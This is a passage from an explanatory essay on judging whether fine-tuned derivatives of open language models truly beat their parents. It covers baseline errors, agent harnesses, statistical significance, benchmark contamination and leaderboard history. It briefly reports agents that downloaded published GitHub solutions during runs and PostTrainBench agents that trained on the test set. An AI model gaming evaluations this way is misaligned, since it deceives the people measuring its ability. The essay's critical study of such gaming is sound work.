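A gain can also be false because the parent's score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers for this problem in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for the parent with Alibaba's published figures or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a parent score well below these figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested parent. Likely causes of the low parent scores included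 the wrong format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature and a low token limit.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention because training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, not far below the 28.8 points from correct rewards. The paper's score for the original model was about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gain from random rewards to about 6 points. Even the model trained on correct rewards, at about 78%, scored below the 82.9% they measured for the official instruction-tuned version.

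This comparison also has a weakness, because the trained model's score and its parent's score come from different set-ups. A better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. Checking this would require running both models in the same set-up, but Chandak and colleagues knew of no public weights for the trained models. Their critique therefore shows that the papers gave poor evidence for their gains, but it doesn't show that the gains were zero. The critique is also not independent of *A Sober Look*, because it relies on that paper's measurements and Prabhu is an author of both.

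### The agent harness

In agent tasks, both models also need to run in the same harness, because some published differences between harnesses are very large. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a developer's account of several fine-tuning attempts, lists the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 in four harnesses. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes, 41.5% in OpenHands, 35.2% in Terminus 2 and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent. If an original model were scored in Terminus 2 and a modified version in Codex CLI, a similar gap of 14 points could appear even if the modification had no effect.

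*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap: Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a shortened SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34% in another. But studies from this autumn that used current models found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% of 53 tasks in the neutral mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code, which is made by the model's own developer.

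Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness a second time, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. No harness was consistently better across seven models, though some pairings stood out. On the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even though it had done so badly with Qwen3.8-27B.

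The very large gaps may come mostly from a poor fit between model, harness and benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A derivative can also fit one harness unusually well because its maker trained it there. Liu and Han cite fine-tunes that lost as much as 29 points outside their training harness. Testing the parent and the derivative in that harness and in one that neither was trained on would show how much of a gain depends on how well the model fits the harness.

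Web access, time limits, numerical precision and the harness also need to match. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. The developer of the Qwen3.6-27B fine-tunes gave one version an hour per task and the parent three hours, and disclosed the difference. The parent, stored at four bits, solved 42.7% of the tasks in a harness called Pi. Alibaba's published figure for the same model is 59.3%, at 16 bits in a different harness, Terminus 2. Comparing a fine-tune's result in Pi with Alibaba's figure would put the fine-tune at a disadvantage of nearly 17 points unrelated to fine-tuning.

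### How large a difference has to be

Even under the same conditions, two models' scores can differ by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluator reran the test with n new questions of the same kind. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. For a model that solves 55% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

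When two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each model scores near 50% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points.

Scoring both models on the same questions allows a more precise, paired comparison. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in scores. Suppose the derivative alone solves a share b of the n questions, and the parent alone solves a share c. The derivative's gain is b − c, and the models disagree on a share d = b + c. The standard error of the gain is √((d − (b − c)²)/n), which is close to √(d/n) because the squared gain is normally tiny. The test can therefore detect smaller gains when the models disagree less often.

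One developer recently fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small official release from Alibaba, on successful software repairs written by a stronger model. The developer first removed poor examples and excluded clumsy steps from the training signal. According to the fine-tuned model's Hugging Face page, it solved 275 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the parent solved 224 and a simpler fine-tune without this clean-up solved 255, all running in mini-SWE-agent.

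The gain over the parent is 51 tasks, or 10.2 points. That is more than three times the unpaired standard error of 3.1 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gain over the simpler fine-tune is 20 tasks, or 4.0 points, which is only 1.3 times the unpaired standard error, so two equally good models could easily differ by that much.

A paired comparison might settle whether the clean-up helped, but the page gives only totals, so we have to assume how often the two fine-tunes disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 500 tasks, or 100 tasks. The better fine-tune alone then solves 60 of these, and the simpler one alone solves 40. The gain is 4 points, twice the standard error of √(0.20/500), or 2.0 points. An exact calculation treats the 100 disagreements as coin tosses and gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, which is just above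 the customary 5% threshold.

On hard tasks, Liu and Han measured disagreement rates of 13% between reruns of one model and 26% between two different models, which gives a rough range. At 13%, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the gain would be fairly convincing, but at 26% it would be 2.3 points and the gain would be doubtful. The developer could resolve this without rerunning anything by publishing which tasks each model solved.

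More runs would also help. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each model, and a one-point improvement about 36. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in a model's score on those tasks, but only additional tasks can show whether its lead extends to others. Neither more runs nor more tasks will correct mismatched settings, such as running the parent with the wrong chat template, and the extra data will make the resulting false gain look more certain.

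## Checking whether the test questions were in the training data

Even with matched settings and a large test, a comparison can mislead if one of the models trained on the test questions. Suppose a parent model solves 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and a developer fine-tunes it on a dataset that happens to contain 100 of them with their answers. The fine-tuned model can now solve nearly all of those 100, including about 40 that the parent got wrong. Its score rises by up to four points, even if the fine-tuning did not help it answer new questions, and every rerun will show the same gain.

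Contamination means that a model's training data include test questions or close copies of them. Few developers publish their training data, so evaluators usually have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

### How leaked questions reach a derivative

The earliest leaks occur when the parent model is pretrained. Pretraining data consist largely of web pages, and people post benchmark questions on the web, often with solutions. The parent's fine-tunes and quantised copies start out with whatever it memorised. Such a leak raises the parent's score too, but it doesn't always cancel out of the comparison, because the parent may have memorised an answer and still lose the mark, for example by reaching the token limit before giving it. A fine-tune that fixes this problem will gain more on leaked questions than on new ones.

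Tracing leaked test questions back through a model's ancestors requires knowing its parent, which uploaders sometimes leave out. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) offer a way to identify the parent in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*. They ran 1,018 models over the same 10,000 short texts and recorded the probability each model assigned to each text. Models that assign similar probabilities are probably related. One upload from an outside account differed from Meta's Llama-3-8B by less than 0.00001 bits per byte of text, so it was practically a copy. The next closest model, a fine-tune, differed by about 0.01.

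Test questions can also leak in through the fine-tuning data. Developers often build a dataset by combining several older ones, and one of those may include undisclosed test questions from a benchmark. Some leaks are deliberate, as with the PostTrainBench agents that trained on the test set.

Rewording makes leaked test questions much harder to spot. A developer who asks a strong model for "more problems like these" may get test questions back with new names and numbers. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a model paraphrase the test questions of MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the paraphrases. Llama's MMLU score rose to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Searching the paraphrases for runs of words shared with the test would have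 found little.

A merged model can inherit contamination even if the merge used no training data. If one of the source models has memorised a benchmark, averaging its weights with another model's may weaken the memory but won't necessarily erase it. The person who made the merge can truthfully say they did no training, so an evaluator has to check every model it descends from.

### What Nvidia trained its mathematics model on

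Many benchmarks include a published training set. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, according to *MuggleMath* (2023). Training on the first set and reporting a score on the second is normal practice, and so is expanding the training set. *MetaMath* (2023) reworded training questions and generated extra solutions to them. Llama 2 7B did much better on GSM8K's test questions after fine-tuning on the result than after fine-tuning on the original set alone. Some of the improvement carried over between benchmarks. A model trained only on material derived from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, beat a model fine-tuned on the original MATH training set by 20% on GSM8K. Training on reworded questions is therefore legitimate only if the questions came from the benchmark's training set.

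The Llama model that did best on mathematics in the Kahana study is a good test of this distinction. Kahana and colleagues describe it only as Nvidia's official mathematics fine-tune of Llama, with a published score on the same benchmark. That description fits OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which Nvidia made from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia has released the fine-tuning data for this model.

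Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *OpenMathInstruct-2* from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. They had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, write new solutions to the original questions and invent similar questions with solutions. The final dataset has 14 million question-and-solution pairs covering about 600,000 different questions, 592,000 of them invented. To catch invented questions that resembled test questions, the team used a search method from Yang and colleagues, then inspected the results by hand. Judging by the numbers in their diagram, this step removed about one million of the twelve million pairs with invented questions. The other three million pairs in the final dataset are solutions to the original training questions.

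Nvidia therefore followed the rules, and more carefully than most. The problem is the questions Kahana and colleagues used to score the model. They came from *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), a collection for testing software that sends each request to a suitable model. Hu and colleagues do not state whether their GSM8K questions came from the training set or the test set. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports that the collection contains 7,450 GSM8K questions. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319, so at least 6,131 of the 7,450, or 82%, must be training questions.

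The true share is probably close to 100%. A copy of this part of RouterBench on Hugging Face, *gsm8k routerbench 0shot*, begins with a question about Natalia selling clips to her friends. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes the same question as an example from GSM8K's training set. The total of 7,450 questions is also only 23 short of the full training set. So Kahana and colleagues almost certainly tested Nvidia's model largely or entirely on questions from its training data, which included millions of worked solutions to those questions and related ones.

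The table compares their result with Nvidia's own measurements, from Nvidia's *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B-nemo*, the model's Hugging Face page.

| Test | Official instruction-tuned version | Nvidia's fine-tune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions from RouterBench (Kahana and colleagues) | 83.2% | 96.0% | +12.8 |
| GSM8K (Nvidia) | 84.5% | 91.7% | +7.2 |
| MATH (Nvidia) | 51.9% | 67.8% | +15.9 |
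| Omni-MATH (Nvidia) | 12.7% | 22.0% | +9.3 |

The official version does about equally well in both GSM8K rows, while Nvidia's model does 4.3 points better on the RouterBench questions. Its 96.0% there is even higher than the 94.1% Nvidia got by sampling 256 answers to each question and taking the most common one. Nvidia's gain over the official version is 5.6 points larger on the RouterBench questions than in the other row. If Nvidia used all 1,319 test questions, that difference is at least 2.4 standard errors, however often the two models disagree, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two teams used different prompts and token limits, which could account for part of the difference, but training on the questions is the simplest explanation for most of it.

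Nvidia's fine-tune still leads the official version by about seven points on GSM8K and by more on harder mathematics. It really is better at mathematics, but the headline figure of 12.8 points probably overstates its lead on school word problems by roughly five points.

The other mathematics gains in the Kahana study have the same weakness. MetaMath's data, which derive partly from GSM8K's training questions, are popular for fine-tuning models on mathematics, and anyone who used them prepared their model for these same questions. The 40-point gain in the Mistral tree is the result most open to doubt, and it accounts for eight of that tree's 14 points overall. Without knowing what the winner trained on, we can't say how much of the 40 points would remain on the test set. The gains of 7 to 12 points on Mistral's other four benchmarks do not depend on GSM8K, so the conclusion that outsiders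 improved on a weak official version still holds.

### Training for the kind of question in the test

A derivative can gain a benchmark advantage without training on any of the benchmark's questions if its maker trains it on many questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show it can account for large differences between models, though they do not consider it cheating.

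They tested 56 pretrained models, from 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to mention mixing instructions and exam-style questions into pretraining. Larger models trained on more text score higher anyway, so the researchers fitted an equation to separate the two effects:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

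Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pretrain it, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems, including MetaMath's. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, the newer models led by 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

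The extra training did not erase all differences between models. Those with more pretraining still scored higher afterward, and the fitted curve explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. Newer models lost their advantage, though they may have been better in ways these two benchmarks do not measure.

In a second experiment, which bears directly on derivatives, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received further task training, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Someone could have uploaded the copies to Hugging Face and advertised a large improvement that others could have matched by training the originals on a standard dataset.

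The researchers changed the format of the questions to find out what the newer models had gained. Evaluators normally score ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, by comparing how probable a model finds the text of each answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. Switching MMLU to the format without listed options nearly eliminated their lead there. If the newer models had memorised the questions and answers, they should have kept more of their advantage when the format changed. They had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and probably knew little more than the older models.

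The value of such a gain depends on the skill. Few people need a model that is good at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but a tutor that solves more word problems is useful however it learned to solve them. The gain is not enough to show that the derivative's maker found an unusually good method. To test this, an evaluator can fine-tune the parent on a standard dataset for the same task and see whether the derivative still scores higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this adjustment for comparing models with different pretraining. They found similar patterns in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

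### Searching for traces of a leak

When the fine-tuning data are public, anyone can search them for the test questions. Searches for identical runs of words miss paraphrases and translations. In the method from Yang and colleagues that Nvidia used, a program first finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judges whether any of them is the same question in other words. In 2023 Yang's team applied it to two large public collections of training text, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, and found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. An overlap does not show that a model memorised anything, since one copy among billions of pages may have no effect on the model.

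An evaluator who can't see the training data can examine the model itself. One approach uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. Oyama and colleagues present their map of models partly as a way to detect leakage, but they did not look for leaked benchmark questions. Their 10,000 texts came from the Pile, a public collection that many developers used for pretraining. Models trained on the Pile assigned these texts higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would suggest. This identified models that had trained on the Pile, but it does not show whether they had also trained on MMLU.

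An evaluator could adapt the idea by replacing the Pile texts with benchmark questions and comparing them with new questions of the same kind. Oyama and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU for a model with seven billion weights, so screening all 617 models in the Kahana study's Llama tree would take roughly four days. The screening would only identify models that may have trained on the questions, and it could miss some. Many developers fine-tune models to predict only the answers, so a derivative that trained on a benchmark may assign the benchmark questions no higher probability than its parent does.

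A more direct check is to show the model the beginning of a test question and ask it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%, without being shown the end of the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a set published after Qwen2.5's release.

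Guessing cannot explain this, because a mathematics problem can be worded in too many ways. The model's failure on newer problems also shows that it has no general ability to finish them. MATH-500 was therefore in Qwen2.5's training data in some form, probably because the problems had been on the web since 2021. We cannot tell from this finding how many points the leak added to Qwen2.5's score, since the model could presumably have solved many of the problems anyway. The finding also does not show that Alibaba included the questions on purpose, or that its later models have the same problem.

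### Why random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores

The leak is one possible explanation for the odd result in *Spurious Rewards*, where training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Most of the reported gain may come from measuring the parent model's score too low, but about six points would still need explaining.

Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the training must have made the model use something it already had. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that this was Qwen2.5-Math's habit of working through problems by writing short programs, even though it cannot run them. The model is more accurate when it does this, and random rewards raised the share of its answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. The training algorithm favours whatever a model already does often, so it can make a common habit more common without any useful reward. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lack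 this habit, generally did not benefit from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues argue instead that random rewards raised scores because the model had memorized test questions. They generated new arithmetic problems by computer, so that no model could have trained on them, and repeated the experiment. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B and random ones did not. If random rewards had brought out a generally better way of working, the new problems should have shown some gain. But the new problems were also a different kind of task, long arithmetic rather than competition mathematics, and writing a program without running it may not help much with long arithmetic. Both explanations can be true, and neither experiment measures how much each contributes.

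Under either account, a Qwen2.5 derivative can outscore its parent on MATH-500 even when the fine-tuning data contained no information, so a higher score is by itself weak evidence that the derivative learned any mathematics. Such a gain can still be real, since correct rewards did improve the model on Wu and colleagues' uncontaminated problems, but it needs to be confirmed on questions written after Qwen2.5 or in a model family without the leak.

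### Freshly written questions

These checks can all detect signs of a leak. Testing a model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty measures how much a leak affected its score. If the model's ability is real, it should do about as well on the new questions.

The best-known example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI made as a replacement for GSM8K. A team that included primary-school mathematics teachers wrote it over three weeks. The company had every problem reviewed, solved a second time and independently audited. The writers matched GSM8K's difficulty by comparing how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

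The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 points in the first version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) and 8 in the final version. Several model families did worse on the new questions at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But that relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation, so other causes must matter too.

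These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models solve nearly all school word problems. Mathematics competitions are harder and supply new questions every year. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues test models on each new competition soon after it takes place. They found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, the competition on which the makers of Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR reported their gains. But the two AIME papers set each year contain only 30 questions in total, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

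A fresh test may happen to be harder than the original, in which case even models that weren't trained on the original questions will score lower on it. To account for this, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev test a set of reference models on both versions in *ConStat* (2024). They fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the public benchmark from its score on the new one. If a suspect model scores well above the curve, its distance from the curve estimates its unexplained advantage on the public benchmark. To see whether chance could produce that distance, they resample the questions and models many times and repeat the calculation.

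The method can find different kinds of advantage depending on which new questions are used. Paraphrases of the public questions can expose a model that memorised their exact wording, but they would miss one trained on paraphrases, like Yang and colleagues' Llama 2. Newly written questions should expose that kind of model. A different benchmark of the same skill can reveal a model that learned little beyond one benchmark's style.

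When Dekoninck and colleagues applied the method to popular models, they found high levels of contamination in the top three models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This is the most direct evidence on leading community models. It fits the incentives, since a derivative that has learned the answers to a public leaderboard's fixed questions tends to rank higher, however it learned them. They also found contamination in several official releases, including models from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families, so the problem is not limited to outside developers. The method can miss a leak that most of the reference models share, because the curve is then based on inflated scores. The leaderboard result also covers only the top three models on a 2024 leaderboard, so it is weak evidence about the derivatives people upload today.

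### Comparing the gain on a public test with the gain on a fresh one

An evaluator can check whether a derivative's lead over its parent is real by scoring both models on a public benchmark and a fresh test, then comparing the two gains. Suppose a fine-tune beats its parent by 8 points on a public test of 1,000 questions and by 3 points on a fresh test of the same length. On each test, exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions. The paired formula gives a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.08²)/1,000), or 1.4 points, for the first gain, and also 1.4 points for the second.

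The gains differ by 5 points. Because the two tests use separate questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points. Chance would produce a difference this large (2.5 standard errors) in either direction about 1% of the time. A reasonable range for the true difference is 1 to 9 points. The best estimate is that 3 of the 8 points gained on the public test reflect a general improvement and the other 5 come from something specific to that test.

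The size of the fresh test matters most, because it is usually the smaller of the two. With 250 fresh questions instead of 1,000, the gain on the fresh test would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of 3.1. A 5-point difference would then be 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

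Even a clear difference does not prove contamination, because the fresh test may be easier or harder than the public one. Suppose the parent scores 60% on the public test, and fine-tuning multiplies its odds of solving any given question by about 1.4. Its score rises by 8 points, to 68%. On an easy fresh test where the parent already scores 90%, the same improvement adds less than 3 points. The difference in difficulty would then explain the whole gap between the gains, without any leak. Scoring a few unrelated models on both tests, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, shows whether the tests are equally difficult.

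Training on the test task can have a similar effect if the fine-tune learned the public benchmark's phrasing or answer format and the fresh test uses a different one. The same can happen when someone trains ten versions and uploads the one with the highest public score, because that score is probably partly due to luck that will not carry over to new questions. A fresh test of knowledge may also cover recent events that neither model could know about, which leaves less room for any gain.

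Errors in the public test can help separate a leak from these other causes. Most benchmarks have a wrong answer recorded for a few questions. A model that memorised the recorded answers will reproduce these errors, while one that works out the solution usually won't. If a derivative gives the recorded wrong answer to several such questions and its parent does not, the most likely explanation is that the answers were in the fine-tuning data.

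Both models may be contaminated even if the derivative's gain over its parent is the same on the public benchmark and the fresh test. If the parent memorised part of the public benchmark and the derivative inherited that memory unchanged, both models' public scores could be, for example, six points too high while the gain is accurate. If the derivative loses some of the memorised answers during fine-tuning, the public benchmark can understate its improvement. Evaluators should therefore publish both models' scores on both tests, so that readers can compare the gains and see whether each model scores lower on the fresh test.

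## Correcting for picking the best of many models

A fresh test can expose leaked questions, but the top model's score on it will probably still overstate that model's ability. Every score reflects both ability and luck, and a lucky model is more likely to come first. This selection effect arises even when nobody cheats and every model gives the same answers each time, because a random set of questions will suit some models better than others.

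### How much luck adds to the winning score

Suppose M derivatives all have exactly the official version's ability, and each score has a standard error of s. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by

expected excess = s × a(M)

Here a(M) is the average of the largest of M random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.6 for 2 models, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 30, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. It grows slowly because an additional model raises the maximum only if it scores higher than all the others.

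In the Kahana study, every model answered 500 mathematics questions. The official version of Qwen2.5-7B got 89.7% right, so the standard error of its score is √(0.897 × 0.103/500), or 1.36 points. The best of 30 equally good models would appear about 2.8 points better than the official version. Thirty is a reasonable guess at the number of models that could have scored highest, since the official version ranked 30th overall and the hundreds of much weaker models had little chance of coming first. The best derivative gained 2.4 points, which could be luck.

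Assuming independent errors overstates the expected excess, because all the models answered the same questions and part of the luck cancels out of the comparison. If every pair of models' scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation in families of sibling models, which share a maker and a parent. The median on GSM8K was 0.44, which would reduce the expected excess from 2.8 points to 2.1. The Kahana trees mix models from many makers, whose scores are probably less correlated than siblings' scores, so the right figure is likely between 2.1 and 2.8 points.

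The table repeats the calculation for all four trees under the extreme assumption that every model tested was as good as the official version.

| Model tree | Gain in mathematics | One standard error | Expected from luck, independent errors | Expected from luck, correlation 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
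| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Luck cannot explain the gains of 12.8 and 40.1 points, although training on the benchmark's questions may explain part of both. The 5.5-point gain in the smaller Qwen tree is harder to judge. Most models in that tree were much worse than the official version, so luck probably contributed less than the amount allowed for in the table, and some of the gain is probably real.

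The overall scores, based on 2,500 questions, have smaller standard errors of 0.8 to 1.0 points, but the gains are smaller too. If we again set the number of contenders equal to the official version's rank and assume independent errors, luck alone would give the winner an average lead of 1.7 points in the Qwen2.5-7B tree and 2.1 in the Qwen2.5-3B tree. The actual gains were 0.8 and 1.6 points, so the study gives little evidence that any derivative in these two trees is a better all-round model than the official version. The gain was larger than luck would predict in the Llama tree (3.4 points against an expected 2.0) and far larger in the Mistral tree (14.0 points).

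### Choices that developers make before publishing

The number of models in a public comparison understates the number of attempts, because developers usually try several versions before they upload one. During training, a developer may save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of about 55% on a 500-question benchmark, and the developer uploads the highest scorer. If their errors are independent, the uploaded model's score would be about 4 percentage points too high on average.

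Checkpoints from one training run give mostly the same answers, so the real figure is lower. Yang and Chen trained six families of models to measure how alike such variants are. In the families fine-tuned on worked examples, the median correlation between overall scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. In a family trained on preferences between competing answers, which changed the parent much less, it was 0.81. At that correlation, picking the best of 20 checkpoints would add a little under 2 points. Yang and Chen also calculated that a winner picked from 27 related variants must meet the same threshold as one picked from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

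Developers can also choose which prompt to use. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), Hugging Face recalls that when one of its teams tried to compare published models, it found that most developers had used prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance of scoring well.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to mention. Suppose a fine-tune has no effect on ability, and its maker tests it and its parent on ten benchmarks. By chance, the fine-tune will score higher on about five. If the model's page lists only those five, the average advertised gain will be about 0.8 standard errors. If each test has 500 questions and the two models' results differ on about 20% of them, that is 1.6 percentage points. Readers can check whether the fine-tune's page omits benchmarks that the parent's page includes. An omission doesn't prove that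 the missing results were bad, since many developers publish no scores.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to make models' scores comparable. The company ran every submitted model on the same questions with the same software. Hobbyists could rank above Meta or Alibaba, and many tried to. In the ten months to June 2024, the site had more than two million visitors, and about 300,000 people used it each month.

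The leaderboard's first version used six fixed public benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Small derivatives of Mistral 7B soon filled the top places for their size and outscored some models with ten times as many weights. HDiffusion pointed out that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained TruthfulQA questions, in a thread on the leaderboard's forum titled *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Users listed ten entries from the top 20 that seemed to have been trained on these datasets or derived from models that were. They later cleared two whose makers had used a cleaned copy. A Hugging Face employee tested the models, found contamination with at least TruthfulQA, and said the site would flag them and start hiding flagged models by default.

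Merging had spread the problem. One participant in HDiffusion's thread said that people merged the highest scorers to get a slightly higher score, fine-tuned the result on more contaminated data, and then merged those models in turn. Some entries combined eight or more models. The model mindy-7b was a merge based on Marcoroni-neural-chat-7B-v2, which was a merge based on Marcoroni-7B-v3, which users suspected of contamination. In a later report, *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a user wrote that every 7-billion-weight model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

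Repeated merging can inflate scores even without leaked questions. If a model's quirks happen to suit the leaderboard's questions, its merges would inherit some of those quirks. In an ordinary comparison, the lucky advantage would disappear on the next test, but the leaderboard used the same questions every time. Someone who keeps the highest scorer, merges it and selects again is therefore gradually fitting successive models to those questions.

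A model flagged for contamination could still be useful. Two users in the thread said that one such model, go-bruins-v2.1.1, was the best they had tried for writing dialogue or playing fantasy games. Another user agreed that it was more balanced than earlier top-ranked models but found that it failed nearly all of their hard questions. Mixtral Instruct, a larger official release that ranked below it, answered most of them.

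Hugging Face relied heavily on such volunteers. It told InfoQ (2024) that there was no well-established automatic way to detect contamination, and thanked users for quickly flagging suspicious models. It also hid merges by default, which annoyed some of their makers. gate369 complained in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that putting merges alongside flagged and deleted models made the merges look suspect. Hugging Face warned in its *FAQ* that merges can get better test results that do not always carry over to real-world situations.

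In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks. It had evaluated more than 7,500 models by then, and some of the leading ones came from more than 20 successive fine-tunes and merges. Hugging Face said it made the change because models had reached ordinary human performance on several tests, some newer models showed signs of contamination, and some benchmarks contained errors. One marking rule for GSM8K had cut off answers at a colon, which gave several good models a score of zero. The new, harder tests included GPQA, competition mathematics and long logic puzzles. Some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost nothing on the new mathematics test. This is consistent with contamination, but the new questions were also much harder and required a strict answer format.

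Official releases took nine of the top ten places on the new leaderboard, and the other went to Smaug-72B, a derivative from the company Abacus AI. That ranking is weak evidence about derivatives in general, because Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list of prominent models. Derivatives soon returned to the top, including one made by repeating some of a model's layers. Undeclared merges also came back, and in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, Hugging Face asked users to report examples so that it could flag them.

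The ranking was also sensitive to small changes in marking. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers because of their format, and re-marked 3,751 submissions. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

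Hugging Face retired the leaderboard the following month, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In the 14 March announcement, burtenshaw, a staff member, listed several specialised leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work would be more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model. A commenter objected that independent developers had lost their only means of comparing their models with official ones.

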